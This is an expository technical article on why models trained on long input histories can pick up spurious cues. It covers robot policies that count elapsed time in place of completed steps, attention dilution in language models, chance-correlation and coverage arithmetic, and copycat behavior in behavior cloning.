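# Spurious correlation in large-context learning: why models may latch onto incidental features as the input history grows

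## The question and the terms it needs

Many machine-learning models choose their next output from a record of what came before, such as recent camera images and movements for a robot controller, or the text so far for a language model. A longer record can include facts that the current input lacks, such as how many steps of a recipe are already done. But it also includes more features that accompanied the right output during training only by coincidence, and a model that relies on one of these stops doing well when the coincidence ends. Researchers disagree about how much this problem worsens as records get longer, and whether enough varied training data eliminates it.

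*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested robot memory with a task in which a robot must put exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder and then close the lid. A policy is the trained program that turns a robot's observations into actions. Without memory of earlier scoops, the policy could not count them, and it did no better than chance at deciding whether to add another.

Suppose, though, that in every training demonstration each scoop takes ten seconds and the lid goes on at twenty seconds. A rule that closes the lid after two scoops have landed then fits the recordings as well as a rule that closes it after twenty seconds. If the first scoop comes up empty and the second lands, a robot following the twenty-second rule will close the lid with only half the coffee inside.

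Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, found something very similar in simulation. Their robots had to move a cube a set number of times and then stop, in most tests by pressing a button. The policy's memory held 32 past frames, sampled evenly over the episode and stamped with the time. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone gave the correct count of finished repetitions 89% of the time on one task and 80% on the other. When Zhang and An made the robot pause twice for five seconds, which changed nothing in the scene, success fell from 47 to 16 of 50 episodes on the first task and from 44 to 10 on the second. Nearly all the failures were early stops. Success recovered when the robot paused the same way but the pause frames were kept out of its memory. On one task they also tested a grasp at empty air, the closest match to a missed scoop in these experiments, and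 it roughly halved success.

### The terms, applied to the scoops

The *input history* is the past that a model receives when it makes its next prediction. Here, it consists of the camera frames and arm positions up to now. *Context length* is how much of the past the model receives, counted in frames for a robot and in tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model. If $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, a policy with a context length of $k+1$ frames chooses its action from $h_t = (o_{t-k}, \dots, o_t)$. At one frame per second, the coffee robot needs a context length of around twenty frames for its input history to still include the first scoop when it decides about the lid.

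A *causal feature* is a part of the input that determines the right output. For the coffee robot, it is the number of scoops that landed. An *incidental feature* predicts the right output in the training data without determining it. Elapsed time is one example here, and an operator's habit of resting the arm before reaching for the lid might be another. The association between an incidental feature and the right output is a *spurious correlation*. Which features are causal depends on the task. If the recipe called for twenty seconds of pouring, elapsed time would be the causal feature. The benchmark that Zhang and An used includes a task in which a policy has to track time.

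*Imitation learning* trains a model to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, training adjusts the model until its action matches the expert's at each recorded step. Any feature that predicts the expert's next movement, for whatever reason, lowers the error. *Next-token training* similarly teaches a model to predict every item in a sequence from the items before it, which is how language models learn from text. A coffee robot trained this way on recorded images and movements would have to predict both how the grinder looks after a scoop and what the arm does next.

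Developers usually test a trained policy on expert recordings kept out of training, and the error there is the *held-out error*. This test can miss the fault because the held-out recordings come from the same operators working at the same pace, so the twenty-second rule still predicts their actions correctly. A *rollout*, in which the policy acts and its movements affect what it sees next, can expose the fault because a scoop the policy misses becomes part of its history. A difference between the inputs in training and in use is called *distribution shift*. Let $S$ be the number of scoops landed and $T$ the elapsed time. The probability that $S = 2$ given $T = 20$ seconds is one in the demonstrations and close to zero among rollouts with a missed scoop, although the rule linking $S$ to the lid is the same in both.

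### Two views of long histories

Most current robot models avoid the issue by using only the present observation. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, Kadam and Parsa (2026) give two reasons for this. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and policies trained on them can pick up cues that do not cause the correct action.

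On the pessimistic view, that danger is inherent in long histories. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, argue that each increase in context length exposes the model to more features that correlate with the expert's actions without influencing them. One familiar result is *copycat behavior*, in which a policy repeats its previous action instead of responding to the current situation. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, also report that policies "latch onto incidental features" of their training histories. They identify the root cause as limited *coverage*, which is how much of the range of histories met in use also appears in the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. If each attempt at a scoop can succeed or fail, ten attempts allow 1,024 different histories, and skilled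 operators who seldom fail will record only a few of them. On this account, a better training objective does not help much because the recordings lack the cases that would distinguish a good rule from a bad one.

Learning to count is the hard part for a policy. Once it can count, the problem is easier, because it can sort all 1,024 histories into "fewer than two", "two" and "more than two".

The optimistic view is that varied data makes training favor the causal feature. If some operators scoop quickly and others slowly, and some miss and try again, elapsed time is no longer a reliable guide, but the count still is. *MEM*, by Torne and colleagues, mostly at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, credits its policy's good use of memory largely to this kind of variety. Its training data combined robot episodes of differing quality, speed and control frequency with internet video. The paper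 says only that diversity "can prevent" spurious correlations and that the result "may be attributed" to large and diverse data. It also credits the data and not the training objective, which combined next-token prediction of actions with a separate method for generating continuous movements. The broader claim that next-token training on large and varied data largely removes the problem therefore needs a separate argument.

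Marcel Torne is the first author of both the 2025 paper and *MEM*, which suggests that the two positions are closer than they sound. The 2025 paper trained policies on demonstrations of single tasks, while *MEM* used a very broad mixture. Mark and colleagues found that plain long histories matched their own method on one task when there were enough demonstrations. Both sides accept that the data matters a great deal, but they disagree about whether anyone can realistically collect data varied enough to cover the histories a robot produces when things go wrong.

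A large dataset does not guarantee that variety. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces poor generalization partly to reliance on viewpoint, background and texture, and looks for the causes in a large, widely used collection of robot data. Zhang and An's policies also started from a broadly pretrained model, yet they still relied on timing. This weakens the optimistic view but does not refute it. Those policies acquired their memory only in later training on steadily paced demonstrations, while *MEM*'s claim concerns models that also have a history during broad pretraining.

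### Three ways a longer context can hurt

A model may do worse with a longer context for several reasons. It may rely on a false cue. It may suffer *dilution*, in which the relevant input loses influence as irrelevant input accumulates. Or the larger input may be harder to train on. Only the first is spurious correlation in the strict sense, and success rates alone seldom identify it.

A *history intervention* does identify it. This means editing part of the history, holding everything else fixed, and recording whether the output changes. Zhang and An did this by multiplying the time stamps in the policy's memory while leaving the frames untouched and adding no pause. When the clock ran at one and a half times its true speed, success on the first task dropped from 47 to 18 of 50, and every failure was an early press. When it ran at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions. The errors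 followed the direction of the clock change, which would be unlikely if the edit had merely confused the policy. Removing the time stamps did not fix the problem. A policy trained without them still fell to 21 and 14 of 50 under pauses, because the uneventful frames still took up places in its memory and so also conveyed elapsed time.

The same experiments contain a good example of dilution. In a task that opens with a demonstration video, the video and the robot's later experience share the 32 places in memory. Two fifteen-second pauses cut successes from 33 to 7 out of 50. Here the pause frames pushed the video out of memory rather than being mistaken for progress. Zhang and An confirmed this by running the task without any pause but with only as much of the video as a pause would have left, and success fell just as much.

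In language models, dilution works through attention, which weighs the tokens in the input. The weights add up to one, so each added token reduces the weight left for the others, and tokens that resemble the relevant ones reduce it most. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one statement giving a code number for a noun in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. With neutral filler, a small open model still retrieved the code at least 96% of the time. With filler made of similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the same noun, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The task itself causes part of this drop, because nothing in the text shows which of two conflicting codes is correct.

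Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that length does harm even without competition. One model they tested could recite the relevant passage word for word in 970 of 1,000 padded questions, yet its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. Performance also dropped when the padding was blank space, and when they masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. Liu disputes the masking test because masking leaves long gaps in position that models never encounter in training. In the retrieval task, masked filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. But blank space also hurt one of the models Liu tested, on a test of general knowledge. Blank space seems unlikely to offer a false cue, so a longer input can evidently do harm without one.

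That leaves ordinary training difficulty. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a robot push a block from one of two starting places to the center of a table and then back to where it started. With 24 demonstrations, policies with long contexts did worse than policies with short ones, even though the task requires memory. The researchers then scored the pushing and the remembering separately. Long-context policies often failed to get the block to the center and back to either place, but when they managed it, they usually chose the correct place. Their trouble was with the pushing, and more demonstrations largely fixed it. The choice of network also mattered. With a suitable network, a policy given 92 frames of plain history learned from 100 demonstrations to move exactly two scoops of marshmallows, a task similar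 to the coffee task.

Training difficulty and false cues can be hard to tell apart, however. On another of their tasks, with one network design and little data, Agarwal and colleagues found that longer contexts lowered held-out error but also lowered success in rollouts. They suspect overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of a small dataset, made worse by distribution shift. Reliance on a false cue would produce the same pattern, and the false cue may well be one of the peculiarities the model overfits to. The comparison rests on a single training run and involved no edits to the history, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

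### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Theory can show that if time and count agree in every demonstration, no method can separate them from the demonstrations alone. The outcome then depends on which feature the network learns more readily, and theory of this kind does not show which one that will be for a particular network. Finding out requires varying the timing and observing the robot, as Zhang and An did, and their results hold for the policies and tasks they tested. Because they used scripted interruptions and simulated robots, their experiments do not estimate how often such failures would occur in a working kitchen.

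Tests on large pretrained systems come closer to that practical question but isolate causes much less well, because data, network and scale tend to change together. The *MEM* experiments, for instance, varied the memory's design and the stage of training at which it was added. They did not include the same model trained on equally large but more uniform data, which is the comparison most needed to test the claim about variety.

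## Theory: chance correlations, missing coverage and diluted attention

Arguments that longer histories cause trouble can be based on chance, gaps in the training data or the arithmetic of attention. These arguments are worth separating because their formulas lead to very different estimates of how much more data a longer history needs.

### Chance correlations

Suppose there are 200 demonstrations of the coffee task, and the brightness of the room has nothing to do with how high the operator lifts the scoop. With unlimited demonstrations, the correlation between the two would be zero. With $n$ independent examples, it typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.07 here, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. One such feature does little harm, but a model that receives a thousand of them can rely on whichever happens to fit best.

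Among $d$ irrelevant features, the largest correlation with the right output is roughly

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln d}{n}}.$$

The logarithm comes from the shape of the bell curve. Multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, each chance correlation behaves like a draw from a standard bell curve, and the probability of a draw beyond $x$ shrinks about as fast as $e^{-x^2/2}$. The largest of $d$ draws is therefore near $x = \sqrt{2 \ln d}$, where $d\,e^{-x^2/2} = 1$.

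With 200 demonstrations and a single frame of 20 irrelevant features, the formula gives a largest correlation of about 0.17. Extending the context to 50 frames raises the number of features to 1,000 and the largest correlation to about 0.26. With 20,000 demonstrations and the same 1,000 features, the largest correlation is only about 0.026.

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived the full distribution of this maximum. Their result includes a small correction that lowers the typical values for 200 demonstrations to about 0.15 and 0.24. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, also from 2015, gives a similar result that holds for any distribution of the output, provided the features are independent and normally distributed. This is useful for robots, since a gripper command may have only two values.

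The largest chance correlation depends on the logarithm of the number of features, so fifty times as many frames increase it by only about 50%. Bringing it back down to 0.17 would take about 460 demonstrations instead of 200. If chance were the only problem, long histories would be fairly easy to support.

However, a network can combine features, and combinations fit by chance much better than single features do. With 200 examples and 1,000 independent features, the best combination of four would reach a correlation above 0.4, according to Fan, Shao and Zhou's formula. In *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) simulated 60 examples with 6,400 features and found that a combination of four irrelevant features could be practically indistinguishable from the variable of interest.

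Irrelevant features can also do harm even when none of them stands out. In another simulation in the same review, two groups of 100 examples differed in only 10 of 1,000 features. The groups were easy to tell apart using the first two features and still distinct using 40, but with 200 the accumulated noise outweighed the signal. The remedy is to select the relevant features, which is hard because some irrelevant ones look useful.

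#### Why frames do not count as examples

Fan, Shao and Zhou's result requires independent examples, and 200 demonstrations of 1,000 frames each provide only 200 of them for slow-changing features such as room brightness and lift height. The room is equally bright throughout a demonstration, and an operator who lifts the scoop high probably does so every time, so the 1,000 frames repeat a single pairing of brightness and lift height. Putting all 200,000 frames into the formula would shrink the largest correlation to 0.008, which is too low for these features. For something that changes quickly, such as a tremor in the gripper, the effective number of examples is between 200 and 200,000.

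Repetition among the features has the opposite effect. Brightness in 50 consecutive frames is really one feature, so a long history offers fewer than 1,000 separate chances of a lucky match. But when Fan and colleagues made half of 1,000 simulated features correlate with one another at 0.8, the distribution of the maximum correlation did not change very much. This is probably again because the maximum depends on the logarithm of the number of features. Even dropping 500 features would lower the estimate only from 0.26 to 0.25.

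The formula fails for very small datasets. With ten demonstrations and 1,000 features it gives 1.18, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that the strongest chance correlation can get close to 1 as the number of features grows while the number of examples stays fixed.

#### Do larger databases contain more false patterns?

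In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) argue that the larger a database is, the more meaningless correlations it must contain. Their proof uses Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that every sufficiently large collection must contain. For example, every binary string of nine digits contains three equal digits at equal spacing, though some strings of eight, such as 01100110, do not. Because this is true even of strings produced by coin tosses, finding such a pattern is not evidence of anything.

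This is compatible with the formula above because Calude and Longo consider whether some pattern appears anywhere in the data, while Fan, Shao and Zhou consider how strongly any feature on a list correlates with one particular output. Extra demonstrations create more places for a pattern to appear, but they also weaken chance correlations with the expert's action, which are the ones imitation learning picks up.

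The guarantee also applies only to enormous databases. For ten equal digits at equal spacing, even a conjectured bound, far below the proven one, is $2^{100}$ digits. Calude and Longo's further claim, that most correlations are spurious, depends on counting all possible databases equally, and nearly all of those are noise, unlike recordings of people making coffee. Their definition of "spurious" covers only correlations that appear in randomly generated data, so it leaves out a rule such as closing the lid after twenty seconds, which fits the recordings because of how the operators worked.

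### Histories missing from the data

The coverage argument does not involve luck. If each step of a history can go $b$ distinguishable ways, there are $b^k$ histories of $k$ steps, and $N$ demonstrations can cover at most a share

$$\frac{N}{b^k}$$

of them. Mark and colleagues regard this exponential growth as the main obstacle to robot memory. With ten scoop attempts, 200 demonstrations cover at most a fifth of the 1,024 histories. For twenty attempts there are about a million histories, and the same demonstrations cover at most one in 5,000. A hundred times as many demonstrations would make up for fewer than seven extra attempts. That is a far worse rate of exchange than for chance correlations, where fifty times the features required little more than twice the data.

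Calude and Longo give an extreme example of how long a past situation can take to recur. One urn holds 100 numbered balls and another is empty. Every second, a ball chosen at random moves from whichever urn it is in to the other. The average wait before a state recurs is one divided by its probability, so all the balls take around $2^{100}$ seconds on average to return to the first urn, about three trillion times the age of the universe.

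The task is much easier for someone who needs to know only how many balls are in the first urn, because there are only 101 possible counts but an astronomical number of detailed histories. An even split has a probability of about 8%, so by the same rule it recurs every 12 or 13 seconds on average.

Robot tasks often have this kind of structure. The coffee robot needs only its count of scoops. In a task from Mark and colleagues, a robot looks for a key in six drawers. If it never reopens a drawer, there are 1,957 different orders in which it can have searched, counting unfinished searches. But it needs to know only which drawers it has already tried, and there are 64 possible combinations of those. That number still doubles with every added drawer, so structure does not always remove the exponential growth.

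The count $b^k$ measures difficulty correctly only if the correct action after one history gives no information about the correct action after another, so that a policy needs a separate example of each. Language clearly doesn't meet this condition. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, studied next-token training on artificial languages with a tree-like grammar. Correlations between nearby tokens reveal the lowest level of the grammar, and correlations over longer distances reveal the levels above it. A model can therefore learn such a language from a tiny share of its possible sentences.

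*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) uses the idea to predict how many examples such learning needs, and the prediction held for several kinds of network. But the theory assumes a particular learning procedure and does not show that ordinary training follows it.

Cagnetta and Wyart also found that a finite training set resolves correlations only up to a certain distance, which grows with the amount of data. They conjectured that this applies to real text, and the way context length affected a model's error on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles supported this. The previous formula shows why. If a real correlation with a distant token is weaker than the strongest chance correlation, nobody can pick it out from the data. So even where structure avoids the exponential count, a longer context needs more data before the added part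 helps.

The count is also misleading because histories are not equally likely. Suppose operators succeed at 95% of their attempts. Of the 1,024 possible histories of ten attempts, the 11 with at most one failure then make up 91% of the histories that occur, and a modest dataset will include most of those 11. But if the trained robot succeeds at only 70% of attempts, the same 11 make up about 15% of the histories it encounters, so a dataset that covers the operators' histories well can still cover the robot's poorly.

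Structure in the task helps only if the model learns the right structure during training. A clock reading summarizes a long history as compactly as a count of scoops does, and it groups just as many histories together. A dataset can separate the two rules without covering all 1,024 histories, provided it includes enough cases in which the clock and the count disagree. The number needed depends on the training as well as on logic. In Zhang and An's experiments, the policy relied on elapsed time on one task even though it gave the wrong count in 11% of cases.

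### Diluted attention

Attention is the mechanism by which most language models, and many robot policies, combine information from different parts of the input. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the position it is working on, and two more lists, a key and a value, for every item in its input. The match between the query and the key of item $i$ gives that item a score $e_i$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

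$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(e_j)}.$$

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. An exponential is never zero, so every item gets some weight, however irrelevant.

Let one relevant item score 5 points above $n-1$ irrelevant items that all score the same. Its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}.$$

Since $e^5$ is about 148, the weight is 0.60 among 100 items and about 0.015 among 10,000. Each irrelevant item has a tiny weight, but together they swamp the relevant one. To hold the weight at a fixed value $\alpha$, the score advantage has to be

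$$\Delta = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

which grows with $\ln n$. The last column of the table shows a common remedy, in which the model multiplies all scores by a factor proportional to $\ln n$. The factor here leaves the advantage at 5 for 100 items.

| Items in the input | Weight if the advantage stays at 5 | Advantage needed for a weight of 0.60 | Weight if scores grow with $\ln n$ |
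|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 | 0.77 |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary must spread out all its attention when the input has enough tokens. The gap between its highest and lowest attention scores can't exceed some limit $\delta$, however long the input, so none of $n$ items can have a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$.

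How soon this matters depends on $\delta$. The researchers measured it in two open Google models, Gemma 2B and 7B, as they read about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across attention heads, the units that each compute their own set of weights, was 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other. The example's advantage of 5 is therefore realistic, and perhaps generous, because $\delta$ is the gap between the best item and the worst, and the gap between the best item and a typical one is smaller. But one head in the larger model had a $\delta$ of 32.7. Such a head could keep nearly all its weight on one item among a trillion, so the theorem places no practical limit on it.

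They also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Dilution probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the larger sets contained numbers from the same range, so the next-largest numbers were closer to the maximum.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a small language model they had trained to find the one document in its input that answers a question. When the input grew from 500 documents to 10,000, the right document's share of one attention layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so material from the wrong documents had taken the right one's place.

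The researchers also trained a conventional search system from the same base model on the same data. It compares the question with each document separately, so adding documents cannot cause dilution. Its accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, because many of the added documents closely resembled right answers. Most of the drop therefore reflects a harder task, and dilution plausibly explains the remaining difference between 20% and the first model's near-zero accuracy. Two remedies aimed at dilution closed most of that difference. Multiplying the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy to around 17%, and letting the later layers attend only to a shortlist of 256 documents raised it to 18.8%.

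#### How far rescaling helps

Rescaling of this kind is now common. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, cites a proof that a factor of $\ln n$ is necessary to keep attention sharp. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a factor that grew with position helped more than a constant one when a model had to find facts in texts longer than those it had trained on.

But $\ln n$ is the right rate only for certain patterns of scores. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the factor needed depends on how many competitors score close to the top item. If $N(t)$ is the number of items within $t$ points of the top score, including the top item itself, the factor has to grow like the largest value of $\ln N(t)/t$. When all the competitors are the same distance $\Delta$ from the top,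 this is $\ln n/\Delta$, as in the example. With other score patterns, it can grow faster or more slowly. One pretrained model they tested on long texts did best with a factor close to $(\ln n)^2$ or a little above it, while a small model that learned its own factors settled near $\sqrt{\ln n}$. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a uniform factor is insufficient even within one model, because different heads need different factors.

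By the same reasoning, extra length is harmless when the added items score far below the relevant one. If 99 competitors score 5 points below the relevant item, adding another 9,900 that score 20 points below it leaves the relevant item's weight at 0.60, because the 9,900 add almost nothing to the sum. That fits the contrast Liu found between neutral filler and filler made of similar statements.

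Rescaling cannot correct a wrong ranking. If an irrelevant item has the highest score, sharper attention puts even more weight on it, which is why Veličković and colleagues warn against forcing attention to be fully sharp. When they sharpened their trained head more cautiously, accuracy with 16,384 items rose only from 12.4% to 14.0%. If a robot treats elapsed time as its cue for the lid, reducing dilution could well make it repeat that mistake more reliably.

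### What more data of the same kind would cure

If the developers of the coffee robot go from 200 demonstrations to 20,000, with the same operators working in the same way, chance correlations shrink to a tenth of their size. The brightness of the room soon stops predicting what it had seemed to predict by chance.

Coverage improves more unevenly. If operators miss 5% of their scoops, about one demonstration in 400 should start with two misses in a row. A set of 200 demonstrations will probably contain none of these, and a set of 20,000 should contain about 50. But if the operators discard every recording with a miss, the larger set will contain none either.

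Dilution seems to depend more on the length of the training examples than on their number. Gollapudi and colleagues trained their model on collections of 256 documents. A different model, about seven times larger and trained specifically for long inputs, still found the right document among 10,000 16% of the time, though the difference in size makes this a loose comparison. More examples of the original length would do little to teach a model the larger score advantages that longer inputs require.

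Correlations that come from how people produced the data do not fade. In their 2013 review, Fan and colleagues distinguish these from chance correlations and call the problem "incidental endogeneity". They found it in gene measurements from 148 prostate cancer samples. After they fitted a model of one gene's activity, the remaining errors correlated with other genes more strongly than when they shuffled the samples to leave only chance correlations. The same test could be useful for demonstrations, because shuffling which history goes with which action destroys built-in correlations but leaves chance correlations about as large.

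More data can even make a model more likely to rely on a built-in correlation. Suppose resting the arm has a true correlation of 0.3 with reaching for the lid, only because of the operators' habits. In 200 demonstrations, the strongest chance correlation among 1,000 irrelevant features is about 0.25, so the true correlation barely stands out. In 20,000, the strongest chance correlation falls below 0.03, while the true one is still 0.3. An expert's earlier movements also have a lasting correlation with the next movement, usually a much stronger one, because most movements continue the one before.

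## Theory: when a model's own actions feed back into its history

The correlation between an expert's last movement and the next one differs from other built-in correlations because, once the trained policy takes control, the last movement in its history is its own. A mistake at one step then becomes part of the input at the next.

### Why the past predicts the next action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It can get a low error by braking only when the light is already on. The second gets the same images with the dashboard covered, so it has to respond to pedestrians. On the road, the second network drives well and the first does not, although the first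 has more information.

The light is an effect of braking, but it still predicts whether the driver will brake next, because the past influences both. Let $X_t$ be the observation at time $t$, $A_t$ the expert's action, and $Z_t = (X_{t-1}, A_{t-1})$ the previous observation and action. In the causal graph, arrows run from $Z_t$ to every part of $X_t$. Braking a moment ago turned on the light, and a pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is usually still there. An arrow also runs to $A_t$ from the pedestrian, but not from the light. $Z_t$ is therefore a *confounder* of the light and $A_t$, meaning a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other.

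Suppose that in 1,000 recorded frames the driver brakes five times, for 20 frames each time. The light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. It is on in 100 frames, and the driver is still braking in 95 of them. Then

$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95, \qquad p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10.$$

The first number is the share of frames with the light on in which the driver brakes. The second is the probability that the driver would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand at a random moment, which is the usual 10% because the driver would ignore the light. Behavior cloning learns the first number. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on matches the driver in 990 of the 1,000 frames, but when it drives the car itself it never brakes, because only braking turns on the light.

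De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can get $p(A \mid do(X))$ right for every input only if it has the right causal graph. Recordings may not be enough to identify that graph. A standard test for causes checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the past is known. They tried it on a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley. The car's position and speed influence the expert's actions, but the previous action does not. Taken alone, the two causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the next action, and the previous action carried 0.65. Given the past, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so none would count as a cause under this test. The test misses the two real causes because position and speed follow almost exactly from the past and so add almost no information.

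### Why training favors the copier

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trace many such failures to the previous action. They give the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and the driver brakes at a red light for the first 50 and presses the throttle for the other 50. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is right 99 times and wrong only when the light changes. A policy that responds to the light but misreads it 2% of the time is right 98 times on average. Training therefore favors the first policy. In use, however, that policy never drives off, because the last action it repeats is now its own, which was always to brake.

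Testing on held-out recordings cannot reveal this failure. In every recording the driver switches at the right moment, and one step later the copier receives that correct action as input. Its held-out error is therefore 1%, against 2% for the policy that reads the light, and more recordings would only make these estimates more precise. In a rollout, though, the copier is wrong at all 50 steps after the light changes. A faster camera makes the held-out comparison even more misleading. At twice the frame rate, each recording has 200 steps but still only one switch, so the copier's held-out error halves while the light-reading policy's error stays at 2%.

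Wen and colleagues propose that copycat behavior arises when the expert's actions correlate strongly over time and the policy can recover past actions from its history. The first condition depends on the task. If the driver switched more than twice in 100 steps, copying the previous action would do worse than reading the light. The second is easy to meet even if the history doesn't record actions, since two consecutive frames show whether the car is moving.

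*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) shows how hard the second condition is to remove. Lee trained a drone policy by behavior cloning to fly through simulated forests. The policy's median held-out error was about 0.02 meters per second, yet it failed all 60 missions. When Lee replaced the last command in the input with the command from another frame, the policy's output typically changed by 0.85 meters per second. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy relied instead on the drone's measured velocity, which contains much the same information.

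### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. They point out that in de Haan and colleagues' experiments the policy could observe everything that mattered, including the previous action, so there was no true confounder. With unlimited recordings that include every situation, behavior cloning would recover the expert's rule. Even in the brake-light example, the two rules differ on ten of the 1,000 frames, the ones in which the driver starts or stops braking. A policy that responds perfectly to pedestrians gets all 1,000 right, so it does better than the policy that follows the light.

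On this account, the failures come from limited data or from models that cannot represent the expert's rule, and feedback makes them worse by leading the policy into situations with few training examples. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly recommends checking coverage, history length and distribution shift before blaming supervised learning itself.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's error rate on the expert's recordings, $T$ the number of steps in an episode, and $C$ the largest factor by which any situation is more common in the policy's rollouts than in the recordings.

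| Regime | Can the model represent the expert's rule? | Do the recordings include every situation the policy meets? | Most mistakes behavior cloning can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Close to 0 with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, so $C$ is finite | $TC\epsilon$ or $T^2\epsilon$, whichever is lower |
| Hard | No | No, so $C$ is infinite | $T^2\epsilon$ |

The square appears because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ later steps.

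The 2% of misreadings keeps the traffic-light example out of the easy regime. Suppose a situation consists of the light's color and the last action. "Green, last action brake" makes up 1% of the recorded steps and 50% of the copier's, so $C$ is 50. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the Goldilocks bound is 50 mistakes, which is exactly how many the copier makes. If the history also includes the light's previous color, the copier soon reaches "green for two steps, still braking", which never occurs in the recordings. $C$ is then infinite, and the only bound left is 100 mistakes, which an episode of 100 steps can't exceed anyway. A longer history can therefore move a problem from the Goldilocks regime to the hard one, for the same reason that it reduces coverage.

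*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more favorable result for the easy regime when behavior cloning uses log loss. This loss penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert's rule is deterministic, the same at every step and one the model can represent, the number of recordings needed grows at most in proportion to the length of the episode, not with its square. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on this. But log loss still favors the copier in the traffic-light example, where neither available rule is perfect. A copier that gives a switch a 1% chance has a total loss of 5.6 per episode, compared with 9.8 for the policy that reads the light.

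Spencer and colleagues accept that behavior cloning can fail even with unlimited data when the expert uses information that the recordings lack, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. So whether the expert knew something the model cannot see matters more than what the problem is called. For long histories, this is the more important case, because developers usually add history to make up for something missing from the current input.

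### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) studies this case for models that predict sequences of actions and observations. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model acts for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the true chance is one half.

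If $\theta$ is the location of the prize and $a$ the chosen box, the model is using $p(\theta \mid a)$. It should use $p(\theta \mid do(a))$, which equals $p(\theta)$ because an uninformed choice carries no information about the boxes.

With repeated choices, the error can reinforce itself. In another of their examples, an expert plays a slot machine with five arms and knows which is best. The expert pulls that arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. A model that does not know which arm is best starts by giving each a probability of 0.20 and pulls one at random. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities that the pulled arm is the best.

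| Result of the pull | If the pull counts as an expert's choice | If the pull counts as an uninformed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| No payout | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the first column, the probability that the arm is the best one rises even when it pays nothing. This is because an expert would be six times as likely to pull the arm if it were the best, while a missing payout is only three times as likely if it isn't. Ortega and colleagues printed three sample runs of each method. When the model counted its own pulls as an expert's, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated its pulls as uninformed, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three.

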